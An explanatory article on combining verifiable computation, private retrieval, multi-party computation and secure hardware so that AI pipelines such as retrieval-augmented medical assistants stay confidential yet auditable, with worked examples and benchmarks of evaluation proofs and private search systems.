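# Combining verifiable computation and private retrieval in auditable AI systems

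## The proposed pipeline and its building blocks

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography that lets whoever ran a calculation prove to others that the result is correct, often without revealing the input data. Private retrieval methods let people look something up in a collection without revealing to its keeper what they were looking for. Both now matter to AI because assistants based on large language models routinely search outside documents before they answer, on machines that neither the user nor the owner of the documents controls. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, South (2025) argued that developers could combine both kinds of tools with secure hardware in a single system that keeps its data confidential and that outsiders can still audit.

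In a hypothetical case, a clinician asks an AI assistant about a patient whose symptoms fit no common diagnosis. The assistant searches the confidential records of a specialist hospital elsewhere. A technology company runs the language model that reads the retrieved passages and writes the answer. A health regulator sees none of these steps but wants assurance that the system works as its operators claim.

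| Party | In the example | Wants hidden | Wants shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The clinician | The question, which describes a patient | That the advertised model answered, using the right records |
| Document holder | The specialist hospital | Its records, beyond what an answer needs | That only approved software reads them |
| Model provider | The technology company | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | That its model really earned its test scores |
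| Outside auditor | The regulator | Sometimes its test questions, so that nobody trains a model on them | That the tested model is the one in use, and which records lay behind a disputed answer |

Some of these goals conflict. A regulator investigating a harmful answer needs to know which records the assistant found, but those records reveal a lot about the clinician's question.

South's own list of participants is longer. It separates the company that trains a model from the one that hosts it, and includes the people whose data went into training. One party can also have several roles, such as a model provider that owns the search engine. The thesis distinguishes internal from external attackers. An internal attacker runs one of the steps, and might read the clinician's question or secretly substitute a smaller model to save money. An external attacker can only send prompts and study the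 answers. The tools described below mostly guard against internal attackers.

### How the assistant finds and uses the records

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and places the passages it finds in a language model's prompt before the model answers. The method has four steps.

1. Embed the query. A neural network turns the clinician's question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The hospital has already done the same for every passage in its records.
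2. Search. The hospital's server compares the query vector with the stored ones and picks the closest few. A common measure is cosine similarity, the product q·d divided by the lengths of the two vectors q and d. With vectors of only two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against one at (0.8, −0.6), so the server returns the former. Real vectors are far longer, and big collections rely on approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is fast because it skips most comparisons and for the same reason may miss some of the true closest passages.
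3. Build the prompt. Software puts the retrieved passages and the question into one text.
4. Generate. The language model reads that text and writes its answer piece by piece.

In the ordinary version, the hospital receives the query at step 2, and the model provider can read both the question and the passages by step 4. Protecting the model alone does little for the clinician because, as South points out, a system that runs the model privately but searches an outside database in the usual way still leaks the query to the database's operator. Engineers of a combined system have to worry about each joint between steps, where the output of one protected component becomes the input of another.

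### The tools

A commitment is a short value that fixes a model, index or dataset without revealing it, so that nobody can later swap it unnoticed. Commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short string and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. Suppose the hospital publishes a commitment to its searchable records as they stood on 1 March. That fixed version of the records is called an index snapshot. If someone changes a dose in one record from 5 mg to 50 mg in April, the altered collection no longer matches the published value, although the commitment doesn't show that the records were accurate on 1 March. If the contents are easy to guess, the hospital must add a secret random number before hashing them. Otherwise anyone could hash the words "positive" and "negative" and see which one matches.

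A zero-knowledge proof is evidence that someone did a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. NIST's *PEC tools*, a reference page from the US standards institute, describes a prover who, given a public statement x and a relation R, shows that they know a secret w (the "witness") for which R(x, w) is true, without revealing w. The ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a person proving they are over 18 without disclosing their date of birth. Such a proof is worth having because it is sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted.

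In the age example, the mathematics can show that a birth date is more than 18 years ago, but an authority must have vouched for the date. That authority is the root of trust, the signer or device that a verifier must rely on for any proof about the data to be meaningful.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, describes roughly how the method works for AI. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then proves that the committed model produces output y from input u. This is called verifiable inference. The provider can also run the committed model on a whole test set and prove the score, which is called an evaluation proof. South built evaluation proofs and tried them on a range of mostly small models.

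Two practical problems limit what such proofs can do for the clinician. First, proving is slow. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a powerful cloud server took on the order of a minute to produce a proof for a network of about 18 million parameters, and they put the largest language models several orders of magnitude out of reach. Second, the prover must hold the entire secret input in readable form. In the medical example, the technology company holds the weights and the hospital holds the records, so neither could produce an ordinary proof of the whole pipeline unless the other gave up its secret. The survey points to "collaborative" proofs, in which several provers each hold part of the secret input (the witness), as a way round this.

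Private information retrieval (PIR) means fetching an item from a server without the server learning which item the client fetched. The crude solution is to download everything. A neater one uses two servers with identical copies of the database. Say the database holds the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the client wants the third. The client picks a random set of positions, for instance the first and fourth, and asks one server for their sum, which is 17. It asks the other server for the sum over the same set with the third position added (or removed, if it was already there), and receives 47. The difference between the two sums is 30, the number the client wanted. Each server receives only a random set of positions, so it can't tell on its own which item the client fetched.

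This method fails if the two servers share their information, so schemes of this type need a non-collusion assumption, meaning that certain servers do not share information with each other. Single-server schemes avoid this assumption by relying on encryption. Basic PIR also assumes that the client already has the position or label of the item it needs. The clinician's assistant has only a question and needs the nearest passages, so private search for RAG requires more than private fetching.

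Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties jointly compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The ICO gives the example of three organisations that spend £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000 and want to know their average spending. Each splits its figure into three random shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The organisation with £10,000, for instance, splits it into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. Each organisation then adds up the shares it holds, giving subtotals of £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000. These sum to £45,000, so the average is £15,000. In real protocols, the shares come from a large range of numbers that wraps round like a clock face, so a single share reveals nothing about the original figure. MPC does not protect inputs that can be worked out from the result. In this example, two organisations could pool their figures and subtract them from the total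 to find the third organisation's spending.

South's retrieval design uses MPC to spread a document collection over several servers and assumes that fewer than half of them are corrupt. MPC is still slow for running a language model. Allen and colleagues report about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a seven-billion-parameter model. They also note that MPC on its own leaves no proof of correct computation for an outsider to check afterwards, a gap that matters more to the regulator than to the clinician.

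Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy cipher that cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 33 shows how this is possible. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27. A server that holds only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. Since 6 cubed is also 216, 18 is the encryption of 6, and whoever holds the decryption key can recover 6 as the product of 2 and 3. This cipher is far too weak to use and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle any function, but the ICO estimated in 2023 that it takes several thousand times as much computation as ordinary processing. In the medical example, the clinician could send an encrypted question and receive an encrypted answer, but the encryption would not prove that the company had applied the agreed model to the question.

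Another approach is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. Many phones use one to match a face against the stored template, out of reach of other apps. Inside the TEE, the computation runs on unencrypted data at nearly full speed. Allen and colleagues cite an overhead under 7% for a language model of eight billion parameters on a graphics chip with this feature, and close to none for a larger model. Users must trust the manufacturer. They must also trust whoever guards the building, because the server chips now in use are much less resistant to physical tampering than earlier ones.

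A hardware attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, about which code is running inside a TEE. Before the hospital releases the key to its records, its computer can demand an attestation, compare the hash of the running program with that of the program its security staff approved, and refuse to release the key if the two differ. An attestation can be confused with an evaluation proof, which establishes a model's score on a test set but not which machine is answering the clinician today. An attestation can identify the program on a genuine chip even if that program diagnoses patients poorly.

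### Privacy, verifiability and auditability

South uses "privacy" in both a broad and a working sense. The broad sense includes a person's right to control their information. In the working sense, a system is private if it leaks no sensitive information to potential attackers. Sensitive information here means private data used in training or retrieval, details of the model, and what users type.

Verifiability is the ability to confirm that claims about a system hold. For the AI pipeline, South narrows this to guarantees that the computational steps ran, and ran correctly. A few years earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) used the word more loosely in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, calling a claim verifiable if it was falsifiable and people could use evidence and argument to assess how likely it was to be true. Their definition allows evidence from a competent inspector's visit,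 whereas South's calls for evidence about a specific computation, which can come from mathematics or from a chip.

South defines auditability in two ways in the thesis. In the opening chapter, it is closely related to logging and oversight, and lets people confirm how a system behaved, trace a harm and hold someone accountable. In the chapter on retrieval, it is the ability "to identify what records were used" in producing a specific output. RAG suits this narrower definition because the retrieved passages can be kept as a list. South is careful to note that such a list explains little. If the assistant recommends a wrong dose, an auditor can find the outdated record in the prompt, but cannot tell from the list how the model used that record or whether the dose came from something the model learned in training.

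In the medical example, one of the three properties can hold while another fails. The hospital could run a PIR scheme correctly over a database that had been tampered with, giving the clinician privacy but a wrong passage. The technology company could prove that its committed model produced the answer while nobody kept a record of the passages. Or everyone could log everything in plain text, which would satisfy the regulator but expose the patient's information. For the last case, South proposes making the audit trail itself verifiable, so that an outsider can confirm it is accurate and complete even though parts of it stay hidden.

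The quality of the medical advice is mostly separate from these security properties. South excludes biased output, invented facts and poisoned training data from their scope, and compares the properties to the protocol behind "https", which protects a web page in transit whatever the page contains.

### The proposal to stack them

The opening chapter of the thesis combines the tools in an example that follows a medical model from training to use. The model is trained on public data with zero-knowledge attestations, then on hospital data under methods that keep raw records at each hospital and limit what the model can memorise. It is then hosted inside a TEE, with PIR for queries to outside databases. The final chapter describes the tools more generally as "composable building blocks" and gives two ways to combine them. A designer can choose between tools for the same job, such as a TEE or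 MPC for private search. A designer can also use different tools at successive stages or layer them, such as by adding a zero-knowledge proof about a computation that runs inside a TEE.

South's main example is an AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, working in a company. An employee with a digital credential delegates limited authority to the agent, and may use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are an employee without revealing anything else. The delegation can require a model with proof that it passed particular safety or fairness evaluations. The agent sends its query to a data custodian, which searches the confidential documents inside a TEE or through a database spread across several MPC servers. Every component issues a small attestation, perhaps only a digital signature, and together these form an audit trail that contains no sensitive intermediate data.

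The workflow covers most of the medical case if the clinician takes the employee's place and the specialist hospital takes the custodian's, but it gives little detail on how its steps connect. The regulator needs to know that the model that passed the tests is the one that answered, and that the passages the hospital returned are the ones that reached the prompt. South clearly has the first check in mind. In a short fictional scene in the same chapter, an operator finds that a deployed model's attestation does not match the hash of the patched version, and the chapter on evaluations offers a way to challenge a provider on this point. For the second check, the workflow has only the linked attestations. It does not settle what each of them would certify, and a signature shows only who made a statement, not whether the statement is true.

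South acknowledges that cryptographic proofs and MPC are too slow for many uses with large models or in real time, and that building these systems requires rare expertise. Each tool also requires trust in something different: the chip maker for TEEs, non-colluding parties for MPC, and, for zero-knowledge proofs, the underlying mathematics and in some schemes the initial setup. A proof about data is only as reliable as its root of trust, and an evaluation proof is only as useful as its benchmark. The thesis presents the combination as stronger than any single tool, and it does cover more of the pipeline, but a clinician who relies on the whole stack needs all of these assumptions to hold.

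The assumptions also change over time. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards sooner. This matters for an audit trail because a regulator may open a case years after the consultation, and the signatures must still be unforgeable then.

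The final chapter proposes a full workflow but does not implement it, prove it secure as a whole or report timings. South introduces the chapter as one long conclusion that ties together the earlier chapters, whose experiments concern individual components. South's remark in the opening chapter that the medical example is possible with existing technology is therefore best read as a claim about those components. A March 2026 review of the field, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, still listed confidential computing across the full RAG chain and cryptographically verifiable RAG as directions for future research.

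## What a proof of a model evaluation shows

Suppose the technology company in the medical example tells the regulator that its model correctly answers 87% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about rare diseases. The company keeps the weights secret, so the regulator can't run the model itself. The regulator could submit the questions through the company's website, but the website might be running a different model. An evaluation proof lets the regulator check the score without seeing the weights or rerunning the test.

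### The exact claim

The public parts of the claim are the model's architecture f, a commitment C to its weights, a test set D of N questions x_i with correct answers y_i, a scoring rule g, and the score s. The weights W stay secret. The company proves that it knows some W for which two conditions hold:

- C is the commitment to W.
- The average of g(f(x_i, W), y_i) over all N questions is s.

In the example, N is 1,000, g gives 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and s is 0.87. Both conditions refer to the same W. Otherwise the company could answer the heart questions with one model and the kidney questions with another, and report a score that neither could reach alone.

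The proof shows that the company has a model with this score on these questions. It doesn't show how many other models the company tested and discarded first, whether the test is any good, or whether the clinician's questions go to the same model.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method behind the evaluation chapter of South's thesis in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They presented it as the first end-to-end demonstration for models of any type. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can publish once and anyone can check without contacting the prover. The team used ezkl, an open toolkit that some of them had developed.

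### From weights to a published score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn the model into a circuit. The company exports the model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and ezkl translates each operation into constraints, which are equations that must all hold if the model ran correctly. A neuron with weights 3 and −1 and inputs 2 and 4 gives the constraints a = 3 × 2, b = −1 × 4 and c = a + b. For functions that go beyond simple arithmetic, the circuit uses lookup tables. The software also produces a large proving key for the company and a small verification key for everyone else.
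2. Run the test. The company runs the model on the questions in the ordinary way and records each question with its answer.
3. Prove each answer. For every pair, the company fills in the circuit's values (the witness) and computes a proof. The weights are a secret input and the question is a public one. The finished proof contains the answer and a hash of the weights, which serves as the commitment.
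4. Package the proofs. The company combines them into one "attestation" of the score and publishes it. A checker confirms that every proof is valid and that the same hash appears in all of them.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software has to round a neural network's decimals. With a scale of 256, for example, it stores a weight of 0.37 as 95. The proved score therefore belongs to the rounded model. South and colleagues let the user trade accuracy for less computation, and they chose less computation for their larger models. A regulator would want to know how much the rounded model's answers differ from those of the model the company normally runs.

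The ezkl proofs also depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Ezkl takes its parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret.

The architecture usually becomes public because the checker must know what the circuit computes. If the company could use any circuit, it could score 100% with one that only stored the 1,000 correct answers. South and colleagues acknowledge that their system reveals the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer (the design behind most language models). They suggest that later systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers in an image network, though the proofs would be larger. Hiding only some details may not satisfy a company that guards its design as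 closely as its weights.

### What each way of packaging reveals

The simplest package is a file with all the proofs, the model's answers and the verification key. It takes little work to make, and anyone can use it to calculate accuracy or another measure. It also exposes every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train a copycat model. South and colleagues consider this a smaller risk for test answers than for a model's outputs in general, but some providers would still object.

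An open package lets an auditor find things the company did not intend to show. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions concern adults and 100 concern children. The model answers 828 of the questions about adults correctly (92%) and 42 of those about children (42%). The overall score is 87%, and only someone with the individual answers could discover that the model is unsafe for children. South and colleagues make the same point about face recognition, where a good average can hide much worse results for some groups.

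The company can also build an aggregation circuit, which produces a single proof that all the individual proofs are valid. This takes more computation and still reveals the answers. South and colleagues think it makes sense for posting results to a blockchain, but less sense for sharing an evaluation.

To hide the answers, the company needs a custom aggregation circuit that also calculates the score and releases nothing else. Someone has to audit the scoring code, and the company has to adapt it to each type of model and test. For multiple-choice questions, the code only compares and counts. HumanEval, a programming test that runs the code a model writes, is much harder because the proof would have to show that the model produced its tokens in the right order and that the resulting program ran correctly. If a second language model marked the test, its work would need proofs too. The regulator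 would receive the 87% figure and would not learn about the children unless it had asked for separate scores beforehand.

The company can also hide the test questions and publish only a hash of the test set. A score on an unknown test means nothing by itself, as South and colleagues point out, but it can show that a new model beats an old one on the same questions. A regulator could also keep a private test as a fixed standard. However, this design hides the questions only from the public, because the company has to read them to produce the proof. If the company publishes its commitment to a model before the regulator hands over the questions, it can't have trained that model on them, but it could train the next one on them.

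### Predict, then prove

South and colleagues separate running a model from proving the result, two steps that earlier researchers had treated as one job. In their strategy, called "predict, then prove", the company saves the witness when the model runs, which takes almost no extra work, and computes the proof later. It could, for example, publish the proof a week after announcing its test score.

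The same approach works for live answers. The clinician would get a reply at once, and the proof would follow minutes or hours later, or only if somebody challenged the reply. A company that can't predict which replies users will challenge has a reason to use the promised model every time. It also has a reason to keep challenges rare, because each one is expensive. South and colleagues therefore discuss charging users for challenges and rewarding those who show that the company used a different model.

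Delay weakens the guarantee slightly. A late proof shows that the company has a model that can produce this answer to this question, but not that the same model produced the answer at the time. That hardly matters for a test score, but for the clinician, a failed challenge could also come after treatment has begun.

### What the first evaluation proofs cost

In the 2024 experiments, a proof for one input took 0.1 seconds for a simple regression and about 3 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters. The hardest case was nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000 parameters. A proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219 GB proving key, but checking the proof took less than 3 seconds.

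Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. An image generator in the same experiments had about four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but performed a quarter of the operations, and its proof took 142 seconds. Memory was a tighter limit than proving time, because the proving key grows with the circuit and has to fit in the memory of the prover's machine.

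These proving times were too long for serious language tests. At 2,781 seconds per token, one machine would need over 17 years to prove a test of 1,000 items with 200 tokens each. Many machines could share the job, because the ordinary run produces every token before the proving starts, but the total work would stay the same.

### Faster proofs for language models

Newer systems save much of this work by checking large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's arithmetic, without repeating them in full. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 10). Multiplying the second matrix by it gives (65, 87), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (239, 543). The claimed product times (1, 10) is also (239, 543),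 so the claim passes. If the prover had written 23 in place of 22, the claimed product times (1, 10) would have been (249, 543), and the claim would have failed. With random values from a large enough range, a wrong product almost never passes.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies a related check to the product of a 24 × 7,168 matrix and a 7,168 × 512 matrix. The full multiplication takes about 88 million steps, while the number of constraints in the check grows with the combined size of the two matrices, which is about 3.8 million entries.

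*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the baseline for 2025, proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. However, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token. If so, proving a 200-token answer at that rate would take over an hour.

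DeepProve covers whole answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and a circuit reproducing this process would grow with the square of the text's length or have to model computer memory. Gailly and colleagues instead start from the finished text. The model can process it in one pass and predict the next token at every position, so the proof only has to show that each token in the answer matches the prediction. They report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, with checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds.

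At 86 tokens a minute, the test of 1,000 items and 200,000 tokens would take about 39 hours to prove. That is manageable for a regulator that wants one proof per model release. The estimate may be optimistic, because the project's code page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, lists 67 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3 on a server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory. At 27 tokens a minute, the same test would take more than five days. Gailly and colleagues also report 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work. The test would take less than two hours if that rate held for this model.

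The rates on the code page count every token in the text, since proving a 512-token sequence for GPT-2 took 7.6 minutes, or about 67 tokens per minute. The 200 tokens per item must therefore include both the question and the answer. Lagrange Labs lists the Gemma model only as "Gemma 3", a family that ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Proving the Gemma model took two and a half times as long as proving GPT-2, which suggests it is one of the smaller versions.

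### Splitting the proof into parts

Another way to save time is to split the model into parts and prove each one separately, on different machines if necessary. Each part's output is the next part's input, so the proofs of neighbouring parts must refer to the same commitment to those values. If they all do, and every part has a proof, the proofs together are as strong as one large proof.

The parts can be of different sizes. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) breaks a language model into basic operations with a reusable proof method for each, so that engineers can assemble proofs for new architectures. *NANOZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer. Where proving every layer is impractical, the prover can concentrate on the layers that matter most. This takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee, because an error in an unproved layer could go unnoticed.

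Splitting also lets researchers build proof systems for models that would currently take too long to prove in full. Wang prepared a version of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, in which a proof could cover every operation, but timed only individual components. Proving the matrix product described above took 204,138 seconds, more than two days, on a single workstation. About 95% of that time was spent on the weight matrix, and the prover can reuse that part for later questions. The rest still took about two and a half hours, for one of the many operations needed to process 24 tokens of text.

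### The first proofs at commercial scale

The largest published result came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Anthropic researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover works only on those active parameters and loads the model in slices, so it needs only a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

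FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles requests in batches. A batch of 24 requests takes at least 221 seconds, while a single request runs at only 17 tokens a second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Each request is limited to 1,024 tokens. Twenty-four requests of that length in 221 seconds come to 111 tokens a second, so the batch rate also counts the prompt. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes once per model and covers about 16 million requests.

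A few months earlier, the startup Attestable had announced a rate of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Its system also accepted much longer texts, up to about 16,000 tokens. noze's analysis *Cryptographic proofs over inference* (August 2026) noted that the company had not named its proof system or published anything that would let others repeat the benchmarks. Without those details, outsiders cannot assess whether the proofs are sound.

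The table applies each published rate to the test of 1,000 items.

| Work | Model | Tokens per minute | Time to prove 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 0.02 | Over 17 years |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2.4 | 58 days |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 174 | 19 hours |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 86 | 39 hours |
| Attestable, reported by noze | Gemma 4 31B | 3,180 | 1 hour |
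| Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 6,600 | 30 minutes |

The hardware differs from row to row, so the table shows what had become feasible, not how much the mathematics alone improved. The last figure is also a best case, since FlashProve would need about two and a half hours if every 200-token item took up a full 1,024-token slot in a batch.

Checking could then take longer than proving. Pogorelec reports that the proof for a full-length request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. At that size, the regulator would download about 19 GB for the whole test and spend nearly five hours checking the proofs one after another. Because extra threads barely speed up the check of a single proof, the regulator would do better to check 24 proofs at once, which would take about 15 minutes for the whole test if its computer had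 enough memory. FlashProve proves the replies but not the scores, so the company or the regulator would still have to add up the results.

FlashProve also offers unusually strong evidence that its proofs are sound. The team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The fast verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The prover has no formal checks. A fault in the prover should not make a sound verifier accept a false score, but it could leak information about the weights.

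This result supersedes the view, in a survey by Allen and colleagues from earlier in 2026, that the largest language models were several orders of magnitude beyond the reach of such proofs. Maverick is large enough for commercial use. The companies that sell the strongest models mostly keep the models' size and design secret, so an exact comparison is impossible, and these companies would have to disclose more than they do now to publish a proof of this kind.

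Length is the more immediate limit for the medical assistant. Five retrieved passages of 300 words each come to about 2,000 tokens, twice what FlashProve can handle, before counting the question or the answer. The same limit rules out tests that involve long reasoning or long tasks. Attestable's limit would be enough for the clinician's prompt, although noze points out that it is only a sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's normal context window.

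Proving a model's run with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with standard software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A test that takes one GPU-hour to run would therefore take three or four GPU-days to prove. That is a modest expense for a single evaluation before release, but proving every answer to every clinician would multiply the computing bill.

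### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Some methods give a weaker guarantee but require much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computes as it runs. A checker recomputes those numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. This can reveal an altered model, but the checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method doesn't suit a regulator who can't have them. The evidence for it is experimental, whereas the soundness of a zkSNARK is proved mathematically under stated assumptions. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) obtains some assurance from methods that already hide the user's prompt, adding a few extra tokens of computation.

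A checker can check a run by sampling parts of it, without a copy of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run using a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. The checker follows a few random paths from the output back to the input and asks the provider to open only the values on those paths. This takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this method reveals some of the model's internal values to the checker.

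The method relies on different models leaving measurably different traces. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B. Every cheating strategy they tried failed, though an untested one might work. They also describe a version with two competing servers, in which a referee can identify the correct output if the servers disagree. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, so a million steps would need about 20 rounds.

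Sampling is better suited to live services than to test scores. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of exposing a faked answer. A company that faked all 1,000 answers would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. But a company that wanted to raise its score from 85% to 87% would need to fake only 20 answers, and would escape detection about 82% of the time. With a sound zero-knowledge proof, the company would have a negligible chance of getting even one faked answer accepted.

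## What private document retrieval hides, and from whom

An evaluation proof covers only the model and does nothing to hide the clinician's question from the hospital's search server. Private retrieval addresses this problem, but researchers use the phrase for designs that protect different secrets:

- The query. The clinician's question describes a patient. Sending only its vector gives little protection, because researchers have managed to turn such vectors back into text.
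- The documents. The hospital may want to hide its records from a cloud company that stores them, from the people who search them, or from both.
- The matches. A server that sees which passages it returned can often guess the question. If all of them concern the same rare disease, encrypting the query has achieved little.
- The search itself. A small clinic that suddenly sends dozens of requests to a centre for rare diseases probably has an unusual patient, whatever the requests contain.

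Most of the designs below hide the query. They differ more in whether they hide the documents and the matches, and hardly any is meant to hide the fact that a search took place.

### Fetching an item without revealing which one

The earlier PIR example needed two servers that do not share information, but one server is enough if the client encrypts its choice. Suppose the server again holds the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the client wants the third. The client writes its choice as 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 in the position it wants. It picks a secret number, say 101, and adds a random multiple of 101 to each digit, which gives 303, 707, 506 and 202.

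The server multiplies each record by the number in the same position and adds up the results: 12 × 303 + 7 × 707 + 30 × 506 + 5 × 202 = 24,775. The client divides this by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 30. This is the third record, because 506 is one more than a multiple of 101, while the other three numbers are exact multiples and add nothing to the remainder.

A server could break this toy version by noticing that three of the four numbers are multiples of 101. Real schemes destroy this pattern by adding small random errors, which the client can remove afterwards. In basic schemes, the server has to process every record, because if it could skip one, it would know that the client had not asked for it. This accounts for much of the extra computation that private retrieval requires.

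### Why searching by meaning is harder

Fetching works well when the client has an exact key. In *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024), Apple described using PIR with a phone number as the key to find an incoming caller's name, and with a web address as the key to check whether it leads to adult content. The clinician has no such key, so the system must first compare the question with the stored passages.

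Comparing hidden vectors takes many multiplications, and multiplying secret numbers in MPC takes more work than adding them. Suppose server A holds the shares 2 and 1, and server B holds 5 and 3. Their shares add up to the secret numbers 7 (2 + 5) and 4 (1 + 3). To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares, as in the earlier spending example. To multiply them, the servers need 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 28. The two middle products combine a number from A with a number from B, so the servers must exchange disguised messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance.

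A typical vector has 768 numbers, so comparing one question with a million passages takes 768 million multiplications. Hua and Xiao (2026) estimated in *Spruce* that this would take about 9.4 minutes and 88 GB of traffic between two servers. The servers must then find the highest scores without seeing any of them, which takes further rounds of messages.

Ordinary approximate search uses an index to skip most of these comparisons. But the route through the index depends on the query, so the server's operator can learn roughly what the query is about by watching the route. A private design must search everything, hide the route with added overhead, or let some of it leak.

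### Splitting the records among several servers

*Don't forget private retrieval* (Zyskind, South and Pentland, 2024) describes PRAG, a system that splits both the records and the query among several servers. A first version circulated in 2023. In the medical example, the hospital would divide every passage and its vector into random shares and give each server one share of each. The clinician's computer would divide the query vector the same way. The search then has four steps.

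1. The servers compute the similarity between the query and every passage. Each server ends up with only a share of each score.
2. They find the highest score by comparing pairs of scores, then pairs of winners, and so on. To find the next best, they lower the winner's score and repeat the process.
3. This gives them a row of zeros with a single 1, like the one in the toy example. The row exists only as shares, so no server knows where the 1 is.
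4. They multiply the row by the stored passages and send their shares of the result to the clinician's computer, which puts the text together.

PRAG hides the query, the documents and the matches from every server, as long as fewer than half of the servers are corrupt. Each server's operator can still see when a search takes place, because the server receives a share of the query. The assumption about corruption is hard to audit, because if enough operators secretly combined their shares, they could read the records without leaving a trace in the protocol.

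An exact search of 100,000 vectors took up to 10 seconds to find the best one or five passages. The top result was correct 97.5% of the time, and small rounding errors caused the misses. Zyskind and colleagues ran all the servers on one processor, so the timings exclude communication delays between organisations in different places. They also exclude the time needed to prepare the random numbers, a task the team assigned to a trusted dealer.

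For larger collections, PRAG can group passages into clusters of similar meaning and search only the nearest ones. With 100,000 passages in about 316 clusters of 316, a search of the five nearest clusters compares the query with 316 cluster centres and about 1,580 passages. This version returned over 99% of the passages that an ordinary clustered index finds. It greatly reduces the messages between servers, but each server still has to process the whole collection to hide which clusters the search opens. A faster version, which Zyskind and colleagues call "leaky", lets the servers see which clusters are nearest, revealing the general topic of the question.

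Later designs use two servers and are meant to need less computation. *p²RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting the scores. Suppose the clinician wants about ten passages. The clinician's computer sends a hidden threshold of 0.5 and learns that 400 passages score higher. It tries 0.75 and gets 30, then 0.875 and gets 6, then 0.8125 and gets 12, which is close enough. Ming and colleagues report speeds 3 to 300 times those of PRAG when retrieving between 16 and 1,024 passages, although they did not time the final step of fetching the text.

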